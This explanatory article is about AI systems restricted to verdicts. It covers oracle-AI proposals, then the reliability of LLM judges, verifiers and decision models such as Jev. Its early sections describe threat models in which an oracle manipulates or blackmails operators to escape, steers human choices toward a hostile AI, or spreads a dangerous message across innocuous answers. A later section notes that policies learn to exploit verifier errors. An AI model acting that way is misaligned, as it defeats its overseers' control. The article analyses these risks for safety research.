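# What today's AI judges, verifiers and classifiers show about the value of yes/no and scored outputs

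## The idea of a yes/no oracle and the systems that answer in verdicts today

Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, have proposed restricting a very capable system to answering yes or no, choosing from a fixed list or giving a score. These outputs are verdicts, as opposed to free text. The researchers reason that a system that cannot write freely has little room to mislead its readers. Their proposal raises the question of how much useful work an AI can do if it gives only verdicts. Companies already use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in much this way to grade text, score other models' answers, check solutions and filter dangerous requests.

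### Oracles and short lists

An oracle AI is a hypothetical, very intelligent system that can act on the world only by answering questions. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopaedia entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg examined the idea at length in 2012 and cautiously concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an AI free to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, was less convinced. Yudkowsky argued that finding correct answers is itself a goal and that more computing power serves it, so a capable enough oracle might seize resources in the outside world to answer better.

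*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a box that the oracle cannot break out of and examines the remaining risk from its answers, which people read and act on. An oracle might persuade or blackmail its operators into releasing it, or give advice whose side effects lead to its release. The paper models a deliberately pessimistic case in which the oracle chooses one output from a set, at least one output eventually leads to escape, and escape carries the highest reward. An oracle that maximises reward will always choose an output that leads to escape.

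Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of permitted answers, which its operators draw up to exclude anything that might lead to escape. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and they think it "highly unlikely" that either word would free the system. Operators who want more general answers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Nobody has a good way to make this estimate, and an operator who is unsure may have to settle for a list much smaller than the task needs.

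A short list of answers offers protection because people have written every answer beforehand and the oracle only chooses among them. A free-text reply of just 100 letters and spaces can take about 10^143 different forms, and a system that searches among them may find one that influences its reader. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a particular version of this danger, in which an oracle built to give whichever answer is most likely to come true may choose wording that makes the prediction come true.

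That choice can still do damage, because people see the answer and respond to it. If the oracle names a stock, investors may buy it and push the price up. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore restrict the questions as well as the answers. The safe questions are those they call top answer preserving. Write L for the list, R(o′) for the reward that answer o′ would earn, and o = ∅ for the case where the oracle gives no answer. The condition is then

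argmax over o′ in L of E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax over o′ in L of E(R(o′)).

The answer that would have been best if the oracle had said nothing is still the best after people hear its answer. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

A further condition concerns reward. Each answer must earn its reward separately, within a closed episode, and the oracle must care about nothing after the episode ends. In the stock example, the operators ask which company on the list will do best over the coming week, wait out the week, and pay

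R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the one the oracle chose. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0, and then the episode is over. An oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions could give a series of answers, each harmless alone, that together amount to a dangerous message. (Combining the answers of several oracles carries the same risk.)

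This condition is harder to meet than to state because it concerns what the system cares about, which training does not directly determine. In the comments on a contest that Armstrong later ran, one participant pointed out that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model to reduce its error, does not distinguish a system that cares about only one episode from one that also cares about later episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that an oracle with the right motive would be safe under their assumptions, but they do not show how to build one.

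### The price, and an attempt to lower it

This sort of safety makes an oracle less useful. The operators cannot ask a low-bandwidth oracle whatever they like, and they cannot hold a long discussion with it to clarify what they meant. Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that would get useful work out of oracles despite such limits, including $350 for the best question to a low-bandwidth oracle. Entrants had to specify how long each episode would last and how the operators would work out the reward by its end.

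Armstrong's own example is a donor who faces a million possible AI safety projects and cannot tell which would do best. The oracle names team A, the donor picks team B at random and funds both, and after a year the donor judges which did better. The oracle earns its reward if A beats B. Success has no natural scale, so the donor needs team B as a comparison, which costs a second grant. Rewarding a simple win favours teams that reliably do better than most. The 2017 paper instead bases the reward on how much better A did, which favours a team with a small chance of a huge success.

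Armstrong announced in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* in June 2020 that two entries shared the low-bandwidth prize. William_S, a forum user, proposed using the oracle to criticise plans for building a safe AI. People list lines of attack on a plan, and the oracle picks one. They pick another at random, spend equal time thinking about both, and reward the oracle if its line proved more useful. Wei Dai's winning entry was to ask the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime being planned or committed. The oracle can answer only with coordinates on Earth and a type of place to search, such as a basement or a browser history. Police search there, and the more serious the crime they uncover, the larger the oracle's reward. Wei Dai also suggested a "Bug Finder", in which the oracle names a location in a program and a type of bug, and experts look for that bug there.

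Some of these answers are short only in a loose sense. The crime question has more than a trillion possible answers, because that is how many coordinates the Earth's land surface has at a resolution of ten metres, though each answer carries no more information than eight or nine random letters. Having an oracle choose from a short list can also be dangerous. In another of Wei Dai's entries, the oracle chose the best course of action from a list that people had written. A commenter objected that if a hostile AI were about to emerge and would later give the oracle its maximum reward, the oracle would steer people away from whichever option would stop that AI. This could happen even if nothing on the list were worded manipulatively.

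All the entries leave much of the work to people. Someone must write the plan, the candidate criticisms or the program, and someone must then do the search or fund the project to find out whether the choice was good. The oracle can help a great deal by keeping them from looking in the wrong places, but the work it spares them is work that others can still do.

### Systems that already answer in verdicts

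No low-bandwidth oracle exists, and developers today ask for verdicts mostly because software can easily act on them. Their experience is therefore better evidence about how useful such answers are than about how safe they are.

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A developer can also use these probabilities to get a verdict, by asking the model a question and comparing the probability of "yes" with that of "no". Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward. The system, called the policy, produces an output. Something else, often another model, gives a verdict on that output as a number, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that outputs with high numbers become more frequent.

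A judge is a language model prompted to grade, compare or check text, a job that used to need human raters. Decision models are a newer product that returns probabilities over permitted answers and no free text. The start-up TypeSafe AI released one called Jev on 15 September 2026 (Kerner, *Decision models like Jev handle what SQL rules cannot*, 2026), and larger companies soon followed. OpenAI describes its version as a service for questions with "bounded answers" (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026).

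Much of the demand comes from bulk labelling, in which a model makes the same small decision about every item in a huge collection. Kerner gives the examples of deciding whether a support ticket is urgent and whether two donor records describe the same person, repeated over millions of rows. Guard classifiers make similar decisions in real time. They check the messages going into and out of a deployed chatbot and flag the dangerous ones.

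Other verdicts are used to select a model's answers or to train it. A developer can have a model write many candidate answers and use a score to choose the best. A reward model learns from people's preferences to give such scores, and reinforcement learning then trains a model, called the policy, to produce whatever scores well. A verifier marks answers right or wrong. It may be a judge or an exact checker, which applies a fixed rule by computation, as a proof checker does. A proof checker will still accept a valid proof of a theorem that someone stated wrongly. Training on right/wrong marks from an automatic verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

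### Restricted output and restricted use

Some of these systems can only emit a verdict, while others write or reason at length and the surrounding software uses only the verdict. This difference matters for any comparison with an oracle. OpenAI's decision service is of the first kind. When Willison (2026), in *Release*, gave it a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether the photograph contained any mammals, it returned only a probability of 0.0 and a couple of labels. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives an example of the second kind, in which a customer has paid twice and wants a refund. The company can ask an ordinary language model for a small structured record of which team should handle the message and how urgent it is. The model is able to write any text, but the company's software reads only a few fields.

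Systems that answer in verdicts differ from those that write text more in their interface than in the underlying model. Smith (2026) reports in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* that Microsoft made its decision model by retraining Qwen3.5-9B, a general text-writing model, to score the permitted answers in a single pass. Rao (2026) stresses in *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers* that such models skip the written reasoning other models produce before a conclusion.

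Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposal limits what leaves the system but not how long the system thinks. A judge that reasons for pages is therefore a fair stand-in for their oracle, as long as nobody sees the reasoning. Results from single-pass decision models understate what the oracle could do, because those models can't reason at length before answering. When people read the judge's explanation or pass it to another model, the results overstate what the oracle could do, since part of the benefit comes from free text that a low-bandwidth oracle could not supply.

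### How good is a verdict?

Suppose a verifier marks 100 solutions to mathematics problems, of which 20 are correct.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong solutions | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, here 18 of 20, or 0.90. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, here 8 of 80, or 0.10. For a classifier that looks for dangerous messages, TPR is the share of dangerous messages it flags, and FPR is the share of harmless messages it flags. Youden's index, J, is TPR minus FPR, here 0.80. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything has a J of 0, even though rejecting everything would be right for 80 of these 100 solutions. A negative J means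 that the verifier accepts wrong solutions at a higher rate than correct ones.

Precision is the share of accepted cases that truly belong there: 18 of 26, or about 0.69. Unlike TPR and FPR, it depends heavily on how common the true cases are. If p is their share among all cases,

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

With p = 0.2, the formula gives 0.18 / 0.26, the same 0.69. The same verifier's precision would be 0.90 if half the solutions were correct, but only about 0.08 if one in a hundred were, so eleven of every twelve solutions it accepted would be wrong. Readers therefore learn little from a precision figure unless the developer also reports p.

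Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated answers are right. If the verifier had given each of its 26 acceptances a 70% probability of being correct, it would be well calibrated on them, since 18 were correct. At 95%, it would be badly overconfident. Good calibration alone does not make a verdict useful. A system that gave each of the 100 solutions a 20% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose between them. A system that is well calibrated on one kind of data may also not be on another, so Smith advises companies to test calibration on their own labelled examples.

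All these measures treat the cases as fixed, but in reinforcement learning the cases change because the policy changes in response to the marks it receives. Eight wrong acceptances are a minor problem if they are scattered at random. If they share a recognisable trick, they are an exploitable error, which is a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger, and their share will then grow as training goes on.

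Error rates describe only the verdict, not the work around it. An assessment of each practice therefore also needs to cover three things: what the verdict achieved compared with doing without it, what else had to supply the content being judged, and how anyone checked the verdict. These are easy to identify for Wei Dai's Bug Finder. It would spare experts from reading the whole program, programmers wrote the code, and the experts can check the named spot for the bug. An essay grade is harder to check because it doesn't identify a spot to inspect.

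## Language models as judges of text

Essays, summaries and chatbot replies have no answer key. Language model judges grade them more cheaply than people do and, unlike most decision models, can reason in writing before giving a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how developers came to use these verdicts to compare models, filter training data and provide rewards during training. All these uses depend on how often the verdicts are right, which is hard to measure without an answer key.

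### From prompt to pass rate

The developer first writes a prompt that contains the text to grade, a criterion and anything the judge needs for comparison. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) uses such a prompt to grade German law exams, in which students write out a full solution to a case. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, receives the case, an expert's solution and the answer to grade, but isn't told who wrote the answer. The criterion is a rubric that lists ten qualities and the points for each. They include whether the result is correct, whether the answer covers all the legal issues and how well it applies the law to the facts. The judge returns its points in a fixed format, and software adds them up to a score out of 100. If the software cannot read the reply, it sends the request again. An answer passes with 50 points, which corresponds to a grade of 4 on the 18-point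 scale of German law exams.

A rubric can also consist of yes/no questions, which makes errors easier to find. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts, and so knew which facts each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then judged whether each fact on the checklist was present. It rejected 0.1% of the facts that were present (TPR 0.999) and accepted 10.4% of those that were missing (FPR 0.104). With pass marks from four to seven facts, its pass/fail decisions were right for 90% to 96% of the answers. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer who knew the right answers for a sample could find those lines and rewrite them.

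Other judges are far more lenient. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which judges rejected fewer than a quarter of bad outputs.

A judge can also read two answers to the same question and choose the better one, or call a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential paper on the method, compares this format with scoring. Scores may miss small differences between two answers and tend to shift when the developer switches judge models. But comparing every pair takes many more judgments as systems are added, since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

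Small changes in the set-up can substantially change a judge's verdicts. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, therefore define a judge as the model together with the prompt template, the rubric, the text-generation settings, the program that extracts the verdict and the server that runs the model. They gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, 102 pairs of answers from a public benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better. The model chose that answer in 82% of pairs under a neutral instruction and in 59% under a stricter one.

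Developers rarely rely on a single verdict. They average hundreds or thousands into a pass rate or a win rate (the share of comparisons a system wins). Averaging cancels out random errors but not consistent biases, such as the leniency of Zhu's judge.

### Agreement with people, and agreement by luck

The case for using language models as judges first rested on comparing them with human raters. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions with human votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. In 2023 its creators found that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. They also found that the judges were biased towards answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own answers, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts.

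Raw agreement can flatter a judge because two raters will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict. Suppose a teacher and a judge each pass 80 of 100 essays. They both pass the same 70 and both fail the same 10, so they agree on 80. Two raters who each passed 80% of essays at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A judge that passed every essay would also agree with the teacher on 80, but its kappa would be 0.

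Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models from nine companies and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. These are four of the results:

| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, raw agreement | JudgeBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
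| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

Chance agreement probably explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. If the two possible verdicts were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, but the best judge's kappa is 0.51. The raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so much of the remaining gap may come from judges failing to recognise ties.

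A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicts its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (the paper's abstract gives the largest move as 14). MT-Bench tests how well judges predict which answer people prefer, and its ranks mean little because all 21 kappas lie within 14 points of each other. On JudgeBench, where judges have to find the objectively correct answer, the kappas spread over 60 points.

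A judge can also score well overall but poorly in one category. In a further test by Usami and colleagues, one judge reached the required overall score on 485 pairs, but under the stricter instruction it chose the better answer in only 58 of the 154 pairs that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions.

Agreement with human votes may not require much attention to content. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, reproduced 67% of MT-Bench's human votes from the surface form of the answers alone. Judges may also look reliable partly because they miss changes in meaning. The researchers edited scientific claims so that the correct verdict changed, and human annotators confirmed the direction of each change. One such edit changed a claim that a method may improve results in one river basin to a claim that it improves them in all basins. At settings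 where seven judges kept their verdict after about 95% of harmless edits, the judges changed it after only 32% of the edits that mattered.

### Position, length and the judge's own writing

A common test of a judge is to repeat the same question, but this cannot reveal a bias that is the same in every run. Norman and colleagues found that the verdicts of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, hardly changed between runs but depended heavily on the order of the answers. If every pair appears in both orders, an unbiased judge should choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by only 0.2.

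Testing a judge with two identical answers can miss position bias. In a small experiment by Usami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B correctly called a tie on all 40 such pairs. They then gave the model 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements, and showed it each pair in both orders. For 58 of the pairs, it chose the same position both times.

The preference for longer answers has almost vanished by one measure. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Research from 2023 had attributed 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts to length.

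Averages of this kind can hide errors in individual pairs. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the answers. Meaningless padding swayed the verdicts of MiniMax models in about 13% of cases. In the larger study, MiniMax-M2.7 had a position bias of only 2 points and practically no length bias. Yang and colleagues used harder questions, designed to mislead judges, but the two studies also measured bias differently. If a judge switches to the first answer in some pairs and to the second in others, the switches cancel out in the average. A developer who cares about individual verdicts should therefore still ask about each pair in both orders.

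Correcting for length can also do harm if human readers prefer longer text too. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a set of machine-written summaries in which people scored longer ones higher. Correcting the judge's ranking for length reduced the share of the best summaries it recovered from 52% to 43%.

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own writing above that of other models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites several studies that found it. Self-preference matters most when a company's model grades that company's products against competitors' products. It is hard to measure because a model's own answer may actually be better. Researchers need human grades of the same answers to tell a bias from a fair judgment.

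### A judge among several examiners

People also disagree with each other, so a single human grade is an unreliable standard. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 law exams. The highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by an average of 6.5 points on the 18-point scale.

They therefore compared their own judge with several examiners. Five legal experts graded 45 answers, with three experts grading each answer without knowing where it came from. People wrote 15 of the answers alone and 15 with AI help, and AI systems wrote the other 15. The highest and lowest of the three scores for an answer were on average 24 points apart out of 100. The judge's score was on average 10.8 points away from the examiners' mean, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two and a kappa of 0.60 for pass or fail. The judge scored some answers higher than the examiners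 did and others lower, and its average over all the answers differed from theirs by only 0.01 points.

A further test of whether a judge could replace an examiner checked, for each examiner, whether the judge's grades were about as close to the remaining examiners' grades as that examiner's were. On human-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded against three of the five examiners, just above the required half. Claude Opus 4.7 did equally well, and four other judges failed. This evidence is weak because each examiner had graded few answers. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's success rate runs from 15% to 95%.

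The judge did worse on AI-written answers, where its correlation with the examiners fell to 0.64. In a version of the test that used grades from the experts who had set the cases, the judge matched three of the five examiners on human-written answers and none on AI-written ones. All six judges showed this drop. This weakness is serious because developers use judges mainly to grade AI-written text.

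Nagl and colleagues think self-preference can explain little of this, because the six judges came from five companies and ranked the 12 AI systems in nearly the same order, and the drop showed no pattern by company. They also argue that self-preference would have raised agreement on AI-written answers. This argument is weak, because a judge that inflated the scores of some AI systems would normally agree less with human examiners. Comparing AI judges with each other also cannot reveal a bias they all share.

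### Why adding judges helps so little

Developers often ask several judges and take the majority verdict. If each judge is right more often than not and they err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

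The effective number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Kohli measured 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. However many judges a developer added, a panel with this correlation could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

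All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for what independent judges of the same quality would achieve. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. A panel still has the advantage that the developer does not need to know in advance which judge is best.

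More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. A mixed panel of six strong and five weaker judges was worth 3.8. On RewardBench, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges, though the mixed panel did better on a set of safety questions.

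Asking the same judge again adds even less. Yang and colleagues found that a small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one verdict to only 47.5% with the majority of three and 48.2% with the majority of five.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them without improving the judge. The judge accepts a share TPR of the good answers and a share FPR of the bad ones, so

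observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × FPR,

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, and it accepts 41% of a system's answers, then (0.41 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 30%, of those answers are correct. Rogan and Gladen published this formula for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for judges. The developer first needs a sample of answers labeled by people to estimate the judge's two acceptance rates.

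The divisor, TPR minus FPR, is Youden's J. An error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of 1.4 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.7, and ten points when J is 0.1. The formula doesn't help if the judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored chatbots handling customer transactions. It caught only about a fifth of the kinds of problem that occurred, and in one batch it reported none. Only human checks can show how many problems the judge missed in such a batch.

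The formula also assumes that the error rates from the labelled sample apply to the answers being judged. These rates depend on the system as well as the judge, so measuring a judge once and using the same rates for every system saves labels but can give wrong estimates. Suppose the rates above came from system A, whose true pass rate is 30%. System B is also right 30% of the time, but the judge accepts 40% of its wrong answers because they are more convincing. The judge will then accept 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55% of B's answers. With A's error rates, the formula gives B a pass rate of (0.55 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 50%, which makes B look far better than A when the two are equally accurate.

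*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real comparison in which correcting a judge's verdicts with shared error rates gave a confident wrong answer. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Gemma was right 4.8 points more often. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (J of 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correction with shared error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval well below zero. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the confident error, but the interval ran from Gemma being 63 points behind to 53 points ahead.

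Prediction-powered inference did better. This method takes the judge's average score over all of a model's answers and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on the answers that people also labelled. A refined version that gives less weight to poor judges correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimated lead of 14.9 points was too large. It too needs human labels for each model.

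### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues showed that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

Dorner and colleagues start from ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true marks for the model's answers. Even with unlimited verdicts, the best unbiased method makes each human label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. They prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are, so in that case each human label is worth at most two.

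For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge gives 90 correct verdicts. At best, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and also rejects ten right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and ρ² is 0.44. A hundred human labels combined with any number of these verdicts are worth at most 180 human labels.

A judge that agrees with the true marks 85% of the time can still overestimate or underestimate a pass rate by 15 points. Without correcting for this error, a developer could be sure which of two models was better only if their estimated pass rates differed by more than 30 points. A judge can even reverse the ranking of models completely. If several models correctly answer every yes/no question that the judge would, plus some that it would get wrong, the judge marks each additional right answer as an error, so the most accurate model gets the lowest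 score.

In experiments with MT-Bench and with multiple-choice questions, using a judge usually reduced the number of labels needed by well under half. The reduction exceeded half only when the leading models of 2024 graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Replacing the judge's yes/no verdict with a probability helped somewhat, but the reduction was still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

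The limit does not apply where judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model it grades, each human label can be worth up to four used without the judge. Developers may get such a judge by training a specialised one or by using a strong model to grade a weaker one, but a company testing its best model has no stronger model to use.

Later researchers have mostly looked for better ways to use a limited number of labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of human labels a study needs for a given precision. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under some conditions, it is better to spend a large enough budget on labelling new items than on relabelling old ones.

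*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a judge model by training a simple program, on a small set of human labels, to predict human preferences from the model's internal activity. The program was right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for the judge's own verdicts and 66% for a judge retrained with the same number of labels. The judge's verdict therefore leaves out some of the information the model holds about the two answers.

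## Models that return only probabilities over fixed answers

Decision models return a probability for every permitted answer, which shows how close a judge that answers "pass" came to answering "fail". TypeSafe AI released the first decision model, Jev, and within weeks Perplexity, Microsoft, OpenAI and many smaller developers had released competing models.

### From a support ticket to four numbers

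A request to Jev contains a record, such as a customer's message, and a list of questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. For a yes/no question, Jev returns the probability of "yes". For a Choice question, it returns a probability for each option on the developer's list. For a Score question, it returns a position on a scale whose levels the developer has described in words. Jev answers all the questions at once, and no answer influences another.

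Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from a site that benchmarks these models, shows Jev's recorded answers for one support ticket. The customer complains that a third payout has bounced in a week and that two contractors are waiting to be paid by Friday.

| Question | Type | Jev's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this: billing, technical, account or sales? | Choice | Billing, 0.97 |
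| Does the customer need a reply today? | Yes/no | 0.89 |
| How frustrated is the customer, from 0 (calm) to 3 (angry)? | Score | 2.34 |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | Yes/no | 0.07 |

The score is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities. Jev gave "frustrated" (level 2) a probability of 0.66, and "angry" (level 3) must have received the other 0.34, since 2 × 0.66 + 3 × 0.34 = 2.34.

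The developer's own program then acts on these numbers. In Jevals' example, it sends the ticket to the billing queue and gives priority to any ticket whose probability of needing a reply today exceeds 0.9. This ticket falls just short of that threshold, so the outcome depends on a number that a person chose as well as on the model.

The developer also has to break up hard questions. TypeSafe AI recommends asking only what a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds. To rate a start-up's pitch, for example, a developer would ask separately about market size, technical feasibility and how the product differs from others, then combine the answers with a formula.

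### Price, speed and what the makers disclose

TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) and nothing for output. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) sent the model 346,009 requests for $9.15, and a reply took 0.36 seconds on average.

*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), by TypeSafe's founder, claims that Jev is 40 to 200 times faster than equally capable language models on suitable questions. The advantage is much smaller over fast models that give short answers. In Jevals, Jev's median time was 0.44 to 0.48 seconds, compared with 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for six language models. The cheapest of the six cost $0.023 per 1,000 decisions, less than Jev's $0.029 to $0.043, and the most expensive cost $1.50.

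Almeida says that TypeSafe designed a new architecture and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, which is meant to produce accurate probabilities rather than answers that people like. Training a model into a chatbot can make its probabilities less accurate. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI did this with GPT-4, its calibration error on one set of exam questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. TypeSafe has not published the weights, architecture or training data of its model, Jev, so outsiders cannot check how the method works.

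Perplexity discloses more about its model, the Decider, which costs $0.02 per million input tokens. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that Perplexity made the Decider by further training the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 626,033 examples, and that anyone can download it. About 530,000 of the examples came from a public collection of datasets, and an OpenAI model labelled some of the others.

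Microsoft-Decision-1 costs the same as Jev. Microsoft claims the model had the highest accuracy across 36 benchmarks and ran about 35 times faster than OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, but Smith notes that these claims have had little independent validation.

Deußer and colleagues also gave Jev's questions to Qwen3.8-27B, the ordinary language model behind the Decider, and read off its probability for each option. Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 of 37 datasets and lower on nine, mostly by small margins. Some of Jev's lead may come from exposure to the questions during training. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, Jev did better on calculation questions (94.3%) than on the others (91.3%), whereas Qwen did worse on calculation than on the others. Deußer and colleagues consider exposure to MMLU during training the most plausible explanation.

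Developers took up Jev quickly. In *Jev in the Wild*, Ling, Xue and Ye (2026) counted 2,170 public GitHub projects using it a week after its launch. Most used it to judge attributes of a text or to score the text. The count includes experiments, so it measures interest better than usefulness. In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, Willison (2026) lists a program that plays a sliding-tile puzzle and another that asks Jev how many spaces to put before a word.

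Willison also worries that a number alone can hide bias. When he asked Jev whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "good city", it ranked Cupertino first and East Palo Alto last and gave no explanation.

### Whether a decision model can hallucinate

Almeida writes that Jev "can't" hallucinate. This is true in the sense that Jev can only choose from the options it is given, so a single answer cannot name a court case or support team that the developer didn't supply. But a program can combine many answers into text that the developer didn't supply. One program on Willison's list produces chat replies, though terrible ones, by repeatedly asking Jev which symbol should come next.

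Jev can confidently choose a wrong option, and software will act on it as if it were right. The probabilities in a Choice answer always add up to 1, so when every option is wrong, the wrong options still get all the probability. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) describes tests in which researchers removed every correct option. Jev's mean confidence in its answer still ranged from 0.58 to 0.83, depending on the dataset. When the researchers added "none of the above", Jev chose it for 37% to 100% of the lists of options.

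This kind of error can put a wrong citation into a court filing. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each citing an earlier case. The model had to pick the earlier court's holding from five candidates or answer "none of these". For 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

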